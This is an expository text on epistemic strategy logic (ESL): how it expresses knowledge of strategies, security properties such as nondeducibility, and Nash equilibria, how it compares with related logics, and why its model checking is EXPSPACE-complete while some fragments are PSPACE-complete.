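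Huang and van der Meyden prove that their translation preserves the truth of every ATL and ATEL formula under certain conditions. Every state of the environment must count as an initial state, because ATL formulas can refer to agents who change strategy mid-run. The opponents must also be able to use the "random" strategy, which allows every action in every state. Otherwise a deterministic, memoryless opponent would have to act the same way each time a state recurred, and the group would face weaker opposition than it does in ATL.

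Strategic indices can also be used to settle a dispute about nested ATL formulas. Suppose that T1 has a strategy guaranteeing that T1 and T2 together can always still reach some goal. Logicians disagree on whether T1 may give up this strategy when it works towards the goal with T2. In the translation, T1 has to keep its first strategy if σ(T1) is included when the second strategy is selected, and may choose a new one otherwise. The logic with strategic indices can express both readings, while ATL offers only one.

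### Quantifying over global states

With strategic indices, a formula can express what would follow from an agent's strategy. To express that somebody knows which strategy the agent is using, Huang and van der Meyden add two more constructions:

- ∃x p means that the system contains a global state x for which p is true at the current point.
- e_i(x) means that agent i's local state at the current point is the same as in x.

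The quantifier gives x a value but does not move to x, so the rest of the formula still concerns the current point. Strategic indices can take the place of i, and e_σ(j)(x) means that agent j is using the same strategy now as in x. "Agent i knows which strategy agent j is using" then becomes

∃x (e_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i e_σ(j)(x)).

The formula is true when there is a global state x in which j uses its present strategy, and j uses that same strategy at every point that i considers possible. The first condition is logically redundant, since whatever i knows is true, but it makes clear what x stands for. In the guessing game, with B as i and A as j, the formula is false on B's turn if A may use either deterministic strategy. In a system that allows only one joint strategy, it is true for any two agents.

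These two constructions, together with CTL* and the knowledge operators applied to strategy space, make up the full epistemic strategy logic, ESL. They also supply the version of Jamroga and van der Hoek's operator that requires common knowledge. To express that there is a strategy for group S that is commonly known in group H to achieve p, one might try adding σ(S) to the group in the common knowledge operator. This fails because each step in the chains that define common knowledge only has to preserve what one member of the enlarged group sees. One step could preserve S's strategy and change what everyone in H observes, and the next could preserve an observation and change the strategy. Instead, ESL uses x to refer to the same strategy throughout:

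∃x C_H (e_σ(S)(x) → p).

### Nondeducibility

Computer security provides an example that needs ∃x. Suppose that an agent Hi holds secrets and an agent Lo, perhaps an attacker, should never learn anything about them. This property is called *nondeducibility*:

G ¬∃x K_Lo ¬e_Hi(x).

If K_Lo ¬e_Hi(x) is true, Lo can exclude the local state that Hi has in x, and so has learned something about Hi. The whole formula means that Lo can never exclude any of Hi's local states. For one known system, an engineer could list these local states and write a condition for each. But no formula without ∃x and e_i(x) expresses this property for all systems, because the number of local states has no upper limit.

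Huang and van der Meyden apply the formula to the transmission of one secret bit. The sender, in the role of Hi, holds the bit s. An encryption agent combines s with a key bit k and sends the result over a public channel, which Lo can read. The receiver sees both the channel and the key. The encryption agent can send s ⊕ k, which is 0 if s and k are equal and 1 if they differ, or it can flip the key bit before combining. The table compares an "honest" strategy, which always uses the key bit as it is, with a "leaking" one, which flips the key bit whenever it is 1.

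| Secret s | Key k | Honest strategy sends | Leaking strategy sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the honest strategy, each value on the channel is compatible with both values of the secret. The receiver can recover the secret with the key, but Lo learns nothing about it. Under the leaking strategy, the channel carries the secret itself.

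If the encryption agent Cr may use any uniform strategy, nondeducibility holds even in runs where Cr uses the leaking one. Lo sees the secret on the channel but cannot rule out that Cr is honest, in which case the value would reveal nothing. This offers little protection if the attacker wrote the encryption program, for example by planting a virus. Such an attacker knows Cr's strategy, so the appropriate operator is D_{Lo, σ(Cr)}, under which Lo can deduce the secret.

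Wittbold and Johnson had already criticized nondeducibility for ignoring this kind of attack. They proposed a stronger condition, that everything Lo might see is compatible with every strategy of Hi's. In ESL this becomes

D_∅ ∀x ¬K_Lo ¬e_σ(Hi)(x),

where D_∅ p means that p is true at every point of the system. ATEL cannot express the condition, since it cannot refer to what an agent deduces about another agent's strategy.

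### Erasing a credit card number

In Huang and van der Meyden's second security example, a customer buys something from an online merchant M through a payment processor. After the transaction, the processor is supposed to erase the card number, so that an attacker who later breaks into its software finds nothing. The following formula describes a failure:

¬D_∅ ¬(done ∧ ¬exploited ∧ EF ⋁ₓ D_{Att, σ(Att)} (cc ≠ x)).

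Here ¬D_∅ ¬ means "at some point of the system", cc is the customer's card number, and ⋁ₓ means "for at least one possible card number x". The formula is true if, at some point, the transaction is done and the attacker Att has not yet attacked but can later exclude at least one card number. Excluding even one number counts as a leak. The formula includes the attacker's own strategy because the attacker can write to its own variables and must be able to tell a value it copied from one it wrote itself.

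Suppose the processor erases the card number by overwriting it with a random one. An attacker who copies the stored number then learns nothing, because the number might be random. But suppose the processor waits for the merchant to acknowledge the payment before overwriting the number. If the merchant has not responded after a certain time, the processor tells the customer that the transaction is done, to avoid keeping them waiting, even though the real number is still in memory.

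An attacker who does not know how the merchant behaves still cannot tell whether the stored number is real. But the merchant may be an accomplice who has agreed never to send the acknowledgement. In that case, the attacker knows that the processor has not overwritten the number. To find this attack, the engineer replaces the knowledge operator with

D_{Att, σ(Att), σ(M)} (cc ≠ x).

If the merchant also tells the attacker what it observes, M joins the group too. The original formula can therefore be false, making the system appear safe, while the version with σ(M) is true. An engineer has to decide which strategies an attacker might know before a model checker can give a useful result. Huang and van der Meyden add that an attacker with perfect recall would be more realistic than one who reasons only from its present observation.

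### Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a joint strategy in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that two players each make one move at the same time, and that u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs afterwards. Player 1's strategy is a best response to player 2's if the following formula is true before the game:

BR₁ = ⋁ᵥ ( X (u₁ = v) ∧ K_σ(2) ⋀_w ( X (u₁ = w) → w ≤ v ) ).

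The symbol ⋁ᵥ means "for some payoff v" and ⋀_w means "for every payoff w". Player 1 thus receives some payoff v, and given player 2's strategy, no strategy of player 1's would bring more. The operator K_σ(2) keeps player 2's strategy the same and lets player 1's vary, so an operator for knowledge serves here to compare strategies. With BR₂ defined in the same way, an equilibrium exists if

¬D_∅ ¬(BR₁ ∧ BR₂)

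is true.

In the guessing game with simultaneous moves, the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. If player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks 1, player 2 wins, but player 1 would have won by picking 1. In each of the four outcomes, the loser could have won by switching, so the formula is false. If instead both players receive 1 when their numbers match and 0 otherwise, neither can gain by switching when the numbers match, so the formula is true.

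The formula covers only *pure* equilibria, in which players do not randomize. Game theory also allows *mixed* equilibria, and the first game has one in which each player picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. A strategy in ESL can leave several actions open, but it assigns no probabilities to them.

### Who knows whose strategy

When T1 sees Away, Red in the eight-state tunnel, it knows that T2 is outside, but only because it can rely on T2 to follow the rule. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, call knowledge *informed* when agents ignore possibilities that conflict with the strategies the others are using, as T1 does here. With *uninformed* knowledge, an agent considers every possibility that fits its observations, including those in which the others behave differently.

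Both informed and uninformed knowledge can be realistic. Cooperating agents may tell one another their strategies, while the components of a distributed system often receive only their own instructions. Maubert and Murano found that every epistemic extension of ATL and Strategy Logic that they knew of used uninformed knowledge. Research on *synthesis*, in which a program constructs strategies that satisfy a specification, mostly used informed knowledge without making this explicit. The same formula can therefore be true in one line of research and false in the other.

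Uninformed agents do not take even their own strategy into account. Maubert and Murano defend this assumption for an agent that receives its instructions one step at a time and never learns what it would have had to do in other circumstances. They also show that, for agents with perfect recall whose strategy and powers of observation do not change, knowing one's own strategy amounts to remembering one's own actions.

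ESL can express both informed and uninformed knowledge in one model. The operator K_i expresses uninformed knowledge, and adding the strategic indices of all agents to it makes it express informed knowledge. Huang and van der Meyden prove that adding these indices to every knowledge operator in a formula gives a formula that is true at a point exactly when the original is true there in the smaller system that allows only the current joint strategy. The proof does not cover formulas with common knowledge.

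*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows more detailed assumptions about who knows whose strategy. Each state includes a set of sequences of agents. If the set contains the sequence ab, agent a knows b's strategy, and if it contains abc, a knows that b knows c's strategy. The paper applies this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with incomplete information. A player who knows a partner's strategy can draw conclusions from the partner's moves. In the situation studied, the partner can safely make a certain move only if it knows that the player will draw the right conclusion, so it has to know that the player knows its strategy. The paper also shows that agents who have to agree on one of two values need common knowledge of their strategies. Its language has X as the only temporal operator and no quantifier over strategies, so it covers much less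 than ESL in other respects.

### Other logics of strategies

Several logics treat strategies as objects that a formula can name. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman designed the first *Strategy Logic* for games with two players. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalized it to any number. In their version, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ p means that there is a strategy x for which p is true, x p means that p is true for every strategy x, and (i, x) p means that p is true if agent i uses x. The last construction is called *binding*. The statement that agent 1 can achieve p against agent 2 becomes

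⟨⟨x⟩⟩ y (1, x) (2, y) p.

Strategy Logic can express Nash equilibria, which ATL cannot. But it has no knowledge operators, and its strategies may depend on the entire history of the game, including parts that the agent did not see. It can also give two agents the same strategy by binding both to the same variable. Huang and van der Meyden's translation of Strategy Logic into ESL excludes such formulas, because a shared strategy makes little sense for agents who have different actions or see different things.

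Belardinelli added knowledge operators but left out binding. The formula ∃x_i p means that agent i has some strategy with which p is true, but the rest of the formula can't refer back to that strategy or give it to another agent. Strategies can still depend on the entire state, which causes a problem in the guessing game. Belardinelli gives ∃y_B K_B X (B wins) as an example of de re knowledge and says it is false after A's move. By the paper's definitions it is true, because "opposite" counts as a strategy and wins in both states that B considers possible. It is false only if strategies have to be uniform.

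Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, also allow strategies that are not uniform, but their logic can express that a particular strategy is uniform. A formula can therefore require some agents, but not others, to use uniform strategies.

The model checker MCMAS-SLK uses a fourth logic, SLK. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) defines SLK as a combination of the quantifiers and binding of Strategy Logic with K, D and C, in which strategies are memoryless and uniform. If several agents share a strategy, its choices can depend only on what is common knowledge among them. SLK can express elaborate properties of games, for example that a cake-cutting procedure has at least one Nash equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives each agent an equal share. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann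 and colleagues, 2026) also studies an extension of SLK that supports partial binding.

In SLK, a knowledge operator can apply only to a formula that introduces all the strategies it uses. SLK can therefore express that B knows that a winning strategy exists, but not that there is a strategy which B knows to win, because that strategy would be introduced outside the knowledge operator. Čermák and colleagues consider this restriction easy to lift. Huang and van der Meyden point out that the restriction excludes operators such as D_{i, σ(i)}, on which several of their examples depend.

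They also object that SLK cannot represent an environment that makes unpredictable choices. In the tunnel example, a modeller could add an agent that chooses which of two waiting trains enters, but SLK would require that agent's strategy to be deterministic and memoryless, so it would admit the same train every time the system returned to the state "both". SLK would then miss runs in which T1 enters first and T2 enters the next time both trains are waiting.

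| Logic | Knowledge operators | Strategies | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy Logic | none | history-based, need not be uniform | what agents know |
| Belardinelli's logic | K | need not be uniform | the same strategy for two agents |
| SLK | K, D, C | memoryless, uniform, deterministic | knowledge about a strategy chosen outside the knowledge operator |
| Huang and van der Meyden's ESL | K, D, C, also with σ(i) | memoryless; the modeller chooses the allowed set | probabilities |

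ESL may also be unable to express what is common knowledge in a group when all its members know the current joint strategy. Huang and van der Meyden could not find a formula for this. Each step in the chain that defines common knowledge would have to preserve both one member's observation and the entire joint strategy. They suggest a more general common knowledge operator but leave it to future work.

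## Why the full logic needs exponential space

Model checking for full epistemic strategy logic (ESL) is EXPSPACE-complete. Huang and van der Meyden stated this without proof in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic (Extended Abstract)* (2014) and proved it in a longer article in *ACM Transactions on Computational Logic* (2018). They gave an algorithm that uses exponential memory and showed that no algorithm can solve the problem with only polynomial memory.

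### The exact statement

The input consists of an ESL formula, an environment given as a list of all its states and transitions, and a global state for each free variable in the formula. The problem is to decide whether the formula is true at the start of every run in the environment's strategy space. Strategies are memoryless, and agents know only what follows from their current observations.

The input does not list the allowed joint strategies, because such a list could be exponentially longer than the environment. Instead, a fixed rule such as "all uniform strategies" determines them for every environment. Huang and van der Meyden prove two theorems:

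- The problem is in EXPSPACE if a program can test, with exponential memory, whether the rule allows a given joint strategy.
- The problem is EXPSPACE-hard even if the environment has a single agent and the rule allows exactly the deterministic uniform strategies.

Together, these theorems show that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for every rule that a program can test in this way and that allows at least all deterministic uniform strategies. The usual rules are much easier to test than the theorem requires. For example, a program can check whether a strategy is uniform just by comparing the agent's choices in states the agent cannot tell apart.

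The problem is already hard for one agent, so the difficulty does not come from the exponential growth in joint actions as agents are added.

### How many strategies there are

An agent with two actions and 100 possible observations has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) deterministic uniform strategies, but a program can store any one of them in 100 bits, one for each observation. If a strategy may also leave both actions open, each observation has three options and there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ strategies, but 200 bits are still enough to store one.

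The tunnel with two trains shows how the numbers multiply when there are several agents.

| Agent | Possible observations | Actions | Deterministic uniform strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 6 | 4 | 4,096 |
| T2 | 6 | 4 | 4,096 |
| controller | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| all three together | | | 4,294,967,296 |

There are thus about 4.3 billion joint strategies, each of which fits in 32 bits. A program can go through them one at a time with very little memory. It needs a lot of memory only if it has to store information about many of them at once.

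### An algorithm that uses exponential memory

The algorithm removes everything that is special to ESL and leaves an ordinary problem about time and knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Go through all joint strategies and keep those that the rule allows.
2. Form all pairs (s, α) in which the joint strategy α can lead from an initial state to the state s. These pairs are the states of a new system.
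3. Draw an arrow from (s, α) to (t, α) if some joint action that α allows in s leads to t.
4. Let agent i observe in (s, α) what it observes in s, and let σ(i) observe i's strategy.
5. Give each pair a label of its own, a basic fact that is true in that pair and nowhere else.
6. Replace each subformula ∃x p by a long "or" with one copy of p for every pair that x could stand for.
7. In each copy, replace eᵢ(x) by an "or" of labels, one for every pair in which i's local state is the same as in x.

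(The printed definition of the arrows omits the condition that α must allow the action, but the construction needs it.)

The guessing game gives a small example. Suppose that player A may use either of two strategies, "pick 0" or "pick 1". Player B knows which one A is using if

∃x (e_σ(A)(x) ∧ K_B e_σ(A)(x)).

Let p₀ be the "or" of the labels of all pairs in which A's strategy is "pick 0", and let p₁ be the same for "pick 1". Many copies of the subformula are identical, and after merging them one gets

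(p₀ ∧ K_B p₀) ∨ (p₁ ∧ K_B p₁).

This formula contains neither quantifiers nor variables, so it belongs to CTL* with knowledge.

Model checking for CTL* with knowledge needs only polynomial memory. The procedure guesses, for each state and each subformula that begins with a knowledge operator, whether the subformula is true there. It then treats these subformulas as basic facts, so that an LTL model checker can deal with the rest, and uses the same method to verify the guesses. (It handles the operator A like a knowledge operator.)

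Its memory use is polynomial in the size of its own input, but steps 1 to 7 make that input exponentially larger than the original. In the tunnel, 288 states and 4.3 billion joint strategies form up to 1.2 trillion pairs, so a formula with one ∃x inside another would expand to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ copies of its innermost part. In general, P pairs and k nested quantifiers produce Pᵏ copies. If P is exponential in the length of the original input, so is Pᵏ. A polynomial of an exponential is still exponential, so the whole procedure uses exponential memory.

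This half of the proof doesn't settle whether a better algorithm exists, and the large number of strategies doesn't rule one out. If a formula contains neither ∃x nor eᵢ(x), polynomial memory is enough even though the strategies are the same, because a program can generate the pairs as it needs them instead of writing out the list.

### Writing a computation into a run

To prove that the full logic has no such shortcut, Huang and van der Meyden reduce every problem in EXPSPACE to model checking for ESL. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell. In each step, the machine reads the symbol at the head, writes a new one, moves the head one cell to the left or right, and may change its internal state.

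Let T be a Turing machine that solves some EXPSPACE-complete problem. On inputs of length n it uses a tape of 2ᴺ cells, where N is a polynomial in n. The reduction turns an input w for T into an environment and a formula that is true in that environment exactly if T accepts w.

A *configuration* is a complete description of the machine at one moment, written as a row of 2ᴺ *cell symbols*. Each cell symbol consists of the tape symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. After each step, a cell's new symbol depends only on the previous symbols of that cell and its two neighbours.

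The idea is to write the successive configurations one after another along a single run. For each cell, the run passes through a state that represents the cell symbol and then through N states that represent the cell's address in binary, with the lowest bit first. The environment has three kinds of states:

- one state for each cell symbol
- two bit states, for 0 and 1
- 2N side states (tᵢ, j), where i is a number from 0 to N − 1 and j is 0 or 1

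The single agent has two actions, a₀ and a₁, which do not affect the symbol and bit states. From a symbol, the system can move to either bit. From a bit, it can move to either bit or to any symbol. The system's runs therefore include every sequence of symbols with strings of bits between them, and almost all of these sequences are nonsense.

The actions matter only in the side states, where a₀ leads from (tᵢ, j) to (tᵢ, 0) and a₁ leads to (tᵢ, 1). The agent sees i but not j, so a uniform strategy must choose the same action in (tᵢ, 0) and (tᵢ, 1). A deterministic uniform strategy therefore makes one choice for each of the N values of i, and these choices encode an N-bit number that can serve as the address of a cell. The side states, which no run connects with the rest of the system, exist only to give the agent enough strategies.

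The formula has the form

(clock ∧ count ∧ init ∧ pad ∧ trans) → accept,

which means that every run that correctly represents T's computation on w reaches an accepting configuration. The parts have the following meanings:

- *clock*: after every symbol come exactly N bits and then another symbol.
- *count*: the addresses run from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1 and then start again at 0.
- *init*: the first configuration contains the input w, with the head at its first symbol and blanks everywhere else.
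- *pad*: the first and last cells are always blank. (The machine never moves its head there.)
- *trans*: every other cell follows by T's rules from the same cell and its neighbours in the configuration before.
- *accept*: at some time the machine is in its accepting state.

Huang and van der Meyden define *pad* but leave it out when they assemble the final formula, apparently by oversight.

All of these conditions except *trans* are short LTL formulas. The formula for *count* has to compare each address with the next one, which begins only N + 1 steps later. Adding one to a binary number turns the 1s at its low end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the other bits unchanged. With the lowest bit first, 110 (three) becomes 001 (four).

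For *trans*, the formula has to compare a cell with the same cell in the next configuration, which is exponentially many steps away. It uses ∃x to make this comparison.

### An example with eight cells

Let N = 3. The tape has 8 cells, each cell takes up 4 steps of the run, and each configuration takes up 32. Suppose that whenever the machine is in state q and reads a 1, it replaces the 1 with a 0, moves right and stays in q. The input is 11. Write 1q for a cell that contains a 1 and also the head, with the machine in state q. The first two configurations then appear in the run as follows:

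| Cell | Address, lowest bit first | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | step 0: blank | step 32: blank |
| 1 | 100 | step 4: 1q | step 36: 0 |
| 2 | 010 | step 8: 1 | step 40: 1q |
| 3 | 110 | step 12: blank | step 44: blank |
| 4 | 001 | step 16: blank | step 48: blank |
| 5 | 101 | step 20: blank | step 52: blank |
| 6 | 011 | step 24: blank | step 56: blank |
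| 7 | 111 | step 28: blank | step 60: blank |

The run thus begins with the states blank, 0, 0, 0, 1q, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

Consider cell 2. In the first configuration it contains a 1, with 1q on its left and a blank on its right. By the machine's rule, the head moves onto it, so in the second configuration it must contain 1q. The formula for this condition, which has to hold at step 8, is

∃x ( num(x) ∧ X ( ¬num(x) U ( num(x) ∧ 1q ) ) ).

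Here num(x) means that the system is in a symbol state and the address after it is the number stored in strategy x. The whole formula means that some strategy x stores the current cell's address, and that the next time this address appears, its symbol is 1q.

At step 8 the address is 010, so x must be a global state in which the agent's strategy chooses a₀ in t₀, a₁ in t₁ and a₀ in t₂. The address 010 next appears at step 40, where the symbol is 1q, as the rule requires. If the run had any other symbol at step 40, *trans* would be false and the run would not count as a computation of T.

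The definition of num(x) compares the bits one at a time. Let c be true in the bit state 1 and in the side states (tᵢ, 1), and let tᵢ be true in both (tᵢ, 0) and (tᵢ, 1). Bit number i matches if

Xⁱ⁺¹ c ↔ ¬D_∅ ¬ ( e_σ(1)(x) ∧ tᵢ ∧ X c ),

where Xⁱ⁺¹ stands for i + 1 copies of X. The left side refers to the present run and is true if bit i of the address is 1. The right side is true if, at some point of the system, the agent uses the same strategy as in x, is in a side state for i, and moves to (tᵢ, 1). Every side state is an initial state, so for every strategy and every i there is some run that begins in tᵢ and reveals the strategy's choice there.

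The agent's strategy on the present run plays no part in any of this. Neither does the agent's knowledge, since the only knowledge operator is D_∅, "at every point of the system". ESL could even do without the other operators for distributed knowledge. With e_G(x) meaning that every member of the group G has the same local state as in x, D_G p is equivalent to

∃x (e_G(x) ∧ D_∅ (e_G(x) → p)).

Since T is deterministic, only one sequence of symbols and bits satisfies all the conditions. If T accepts w, this sequence reaches the accepting state and the formula is true on every run. If T rejects w, the sequence is a counterexample. Runs that begin in a side state can't be counterexamples, because *init* is false on them. Model checking the formula therefore decides whether T accepts w.

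The argument still works if the agent may also use other strategies. For example, a strategy that allows both actions in t₁ can lead to (t₁, 1), so the bit for t₁ counts as 1 in the formula. Every strategy stores exactly one address, and every address has a strategy that stores it.

### Longer tapes

With 8 cells, an LTL formula could do without ∃x by using 32 consecutive X operators to refer to the same cell in the next configuration. But each additional address bit doubles the number of cells while adding only two states to the environment.

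| N | Bit and side states | Cells | Steps per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 22 | 1,024 | 11,264 |
| 20 | 42 | 1,048,576 | 22,020,096 |
| 40 | 82 | about 1.1 trillion | about 45 trillion |

The environment also needs one state for each cell symbol, but the number of these symbols depends only on the machine T, so it doesn't grow with the input. A machine with three tape symbols and ten internal states has 3 + 3 × 10 = 33 cell symbols. For N = 20, an environment with 75 states would then be enough to represent the machine's work on a tape of more than a million cells.

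For N = 20, the LTL formula would contain X about 22 million times. The formula with ∃x compares only 20 bits, and its length is polynomial in N and the length of w. No polynomial-time rewriting can eliminate ∃x in general. If one could translate ESL model checking into LTL model checking, every problem in EXPSPACE would be in PSPACE, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out.

### Why the comparisons accumulate

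The difficulty arises because ∃x occurs inside a formula about a single run. The condition *trans* begins with G, so ∃x applies again at each cell and selects a different address each time. A comparison that begins in one configuration ends only when the same address recurs in the next.

Suppose a program follows the example run step by step and checks *trans* as it goes. Once it has read cells 1, 2 and 3, it has to store the fact that cell 2 must contain 1q in the next configuration. By the end of the first configuration, it has to store what all six inner cells must contain. Later, whenever it finishes the comparison for one cell, it has to start the next comparison for the same cell. With N = 20, there are 1,048,574 pending comparisons. The expected symbols together make up the machine's next configuration, so the program needs about as much memory as T itself.

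When a program checks an LTL formula along a run, each subformula such as p U q is either pending or not, so the program tracks at most as many items as the formula has subformulas. In ESL, a subformula that contains x can be pending separately for each value of x, and there can be exponentially many values.

The memory needed depends on whether the quantifier comes before or after the choice of a run, so moving it to the front of *trans* would not help. In ∃x A p, where p is an LTL formula that may also contain eᵢ(x), one value of x has to work for all runs. A program can try the values one at a time, searching for a counterexample to each and reusing the same memory. In A ∃x p, different runs may need different values. A counterexample is a single run on which p is false for every value of x, so the program has to check exponentially many conditions on the same run. This situation can't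 arise if every temporal operator comes with its own A or E, as in CTL, and the CTL-based fragment of ESL needs only polynomial memory.

The construction also depends on an environment that makes unpredictable choices. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) studies Strategy Logic with discounting, in which later events count for less. Model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete with memoryless strategies. In the games it covers, the players' strategies determine the whole course of play, so play starts repeating as soon as it returns to an earlier position. In a game with 75 positions, this happens after at most 75 steps, far too few to write out a tape with a million cells. In the environment for T, by contrast, bit 0 can lead to 0 on one occasion and to 1 on the next, whatever strategy the agent follows.

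Model checking would probably be much harder still if x could store more. In ESL, x stands for a global state, which includes the agents' strategies but not the time or the run. *Hybrid logics* have similar variables that name one particular point. Huang and van der Meyden mention results by Bozzelli and Lanotte on hybrid logics of linear time, which suggest that model checking with such variables would be nonelementary. That is, no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of n, would bound the time or space it needs.

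Other logics of knowledge are EXPSPACE-complete for different reasons. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) shows this for agents with perfect recall and formulas about past events and time limits.

### Compact descriptions

The theorem applies to explicit environments. Switching to a compact description matters more for strategies than for states. In an explicit environment, one agent's strategy is a table with at most one row per state, so it is not much longer than the environment. With a compact description, a single strategy can be exponentially longer than the description. If an agent has two actions and sees 30 on/off variables, it has about a billion possible observations, and one deterministic strategy takes 134 megabytes.

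The controller in the tunnel sees its own record and one request signal per train. Each additional train therefore doubles the number of possible observations and squares the number of possible strategies.

| Trains | Variables in the description | Controller's observations | Controller's deterministic uniform strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 13 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
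| 10 | 31 | 2,048 | a number with 617 digits |

For several related logics, He and colleagues determined exactly how much a compact description adds to the cost. They consider memoryless uniform strategies, as in the theorem on ESL. The results for ATL and SLK involve three further classes:

- Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may put questions to a solver for NP.
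- Pᴺᴱˣᴾ is similar, but the solver handles NEXP, the version of NP in which certificates and the time for checking them may be exponential.
- AEXP(poly) contains the problems that a procedure can solve in exponential time while switching at most polynomially often between "for some" and "for every" choices.

All three lie inside EXPSPACE.

| Logic | Explicit description | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
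| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL*, which allows any LTL formula as a goal | PSPACE-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| SLK | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

Even with compact descriptions, SLK thus needs no more than exponential memory, which full ESL can need for explicit ones.

The hardness proof for SLK also uses strategies as storage, but differently from the proof for ESL. It starts from formulas that assert the existence of Boolean functions with certain properties. For each function, the system has an agent that sees the values of the function's arguments and answers 0 or 1. The agent's strategy is the function's truth table, which for 20 arguments has more than a million rows. The proof doesn't need knowledge operators or the temporal operator U, so removing them from SLK would not reduce the logic's complexity.

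*The Complexity of Model Checking Succinct Multiagent Systems*, by Huang, Chen and Su, placed the problems for ATL and ATL* in NEXP, a classification that the newer results correct. According to He and colleagues, both halves of the earlier proof fail. The formula in the hardness proof refers only to the next step, and polynomial memory is enough to check such formulas. The argument for the upper bound supports only AEXP(poly).

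For full ESL, a program can generate the explicit environment from the compact description and then apply the algorithm with the long "or" formulas. The environment can be exponentially larger than its description, and the algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the environment. The memory needed is therefore doubly exponential, on the order of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a description of length n. The problem is also EXPSPACE-hard, because any explicit environment can be turned into a compact description by numbering the states and writing a rule for each transition.

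As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a lower bound that matches the doubly exponential upper bound. The encoding of Turing machines gives some reason to expect one. With a compact description, N variables can distinguish 2ᴺ kinds of side states, so a strategy could store an address of 2ᴺ bits, and the tape could have 2 to the power of 2ᴺ cells. A proof would also have to show that a formula of polynomial length can compare two 2ᴺ-bit addresses.

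## Restrictions that lower the cost to polynomial space

Full epistemic strategy logic needs exponential memory because it allows ∃x inside a formula about a single run. Huang and van der Meyden describe two fragments of the logic that exclude this combination, and model checking is PSPACE-complete for both:

- **ESL⁻** keeps ∃x, eᵢ(x), the knowledge operators and the strategic indices σ(i), but every temporal operator must come with its own A or E, as in CTL.
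- **CTL\*K(σ)** keeps the knowledge operators, the strategic indices and all the temporal operators of CTL\*, but drops ∃x and eᵢ(x). Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge*, first presented this fragment.

The assumptions are the same as for full ESL, except that a program must be able to test with polynomial memory whether a joint strategy is allowed. The usual rules all meet this condition.

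### ESL⁻: one strategy at a time

The truth of an ESL⁻ formula depends only on the current global state and on the values of its free variables. The rest of the run does not matter. An algorithm can therefore evaluate the formula at a pair (s, α) of a state and a joint strategy, working from the outside in:

- For eᵢ(x), it compares i's local state in (s, α) with i's local state in x.
- For AX p, it goes through the next states that α permits and checks p in each, keeping α the same.
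- For D_G p, it goes through all pairs (t, β) and checks p in those that no member of G can tell apart from (s, α). It skips pairs in which β is not allowed or cannot lead to t.
- For ∃x p, it goes through all allowed and reachable pairs (t, β), stores each in turn as the value of x, and checks p at (s, α).

For U, it searches for a path through the environment under the fixed strategy α.

The algorithm goes through the pairs one at a time instead of listing them all. It stores the current pair, the values of the variables, and one pair for each operator it is still evaluating. In the tunnel with two trains, a state takes 9 bits and a deterministic joint strategy takes 32. Checking a formula with ten nested operators therefore takes a few hundred bits plus some bookkeeping, whereas the algorithm for full ESL may write out 1.2 trillion pairs. The algorithm saves only memory, and its nested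 loops can take an extremely long time to run.

Common knowledge requires more care because the chain of steps that defines it can pass through exponentially many pairs. Savitch's method keeps the space polynomial by trying midpoints and repeatedly splitting the chain in half. For the tunnel, 41 rounds of halving cover any chain that does not repeat a pair.

### CTL\*K(σ): one table per strategy

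A CTL\*K(σ) formula can be true on one run and false on another that starts from the same global state, so the algorithm for ESL⁻ does not work. But a subformula that begins with a knowledge operator has a fixed truth value in each global state. The operator A counts as a knowledge operator because A p means that p follows from the environment's state and all the agents' strategies.

Agents keep their strategies throughout a run, so a run under the joint strategy β passes only through pairs that contain β. A table with one bit for each state and each of these subformulas therefore holds all the information about knowledge needed for such a run. To check D_G p at (s, α), the algorithm goes through every pair (t, β) that G cannot tell apart from (s, α) and applies the guessing procedure for CTL\* with knowledge to the runs under β. It guesses the table for β, runs an LTL model checker from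 t, and then verifies the entries. Because it handles one joint strategy at a time, it stores only one table for each level of nesting and never lists all the pairs.

Suppose that both trains in the tunnel follow the rule from the first example and the controller may choose freely. Let k stand for D_{T1, σ(T1), σ(T2)} (T2 outside), and consider the formula

GF (T2 inside) → GF k.

It means that if T2 passes through the tunnel again and again, then T1 can deduce again and again that T2 is outside. For the eight states that occur, the correct table is:

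| State | start | both | go1 | in1 | out1 | go2 | in2 | out2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry for "both" is 0 because T1 sees the same thing in state in2, where T2 is inside. With k as a basic fact, the formula belongs to LTL, and the model checker finds a counterexample that repeats "both", go2, in2, out2 forever. T2 keeps using the tunnel on this run, and k is never true once the run reaches "both".

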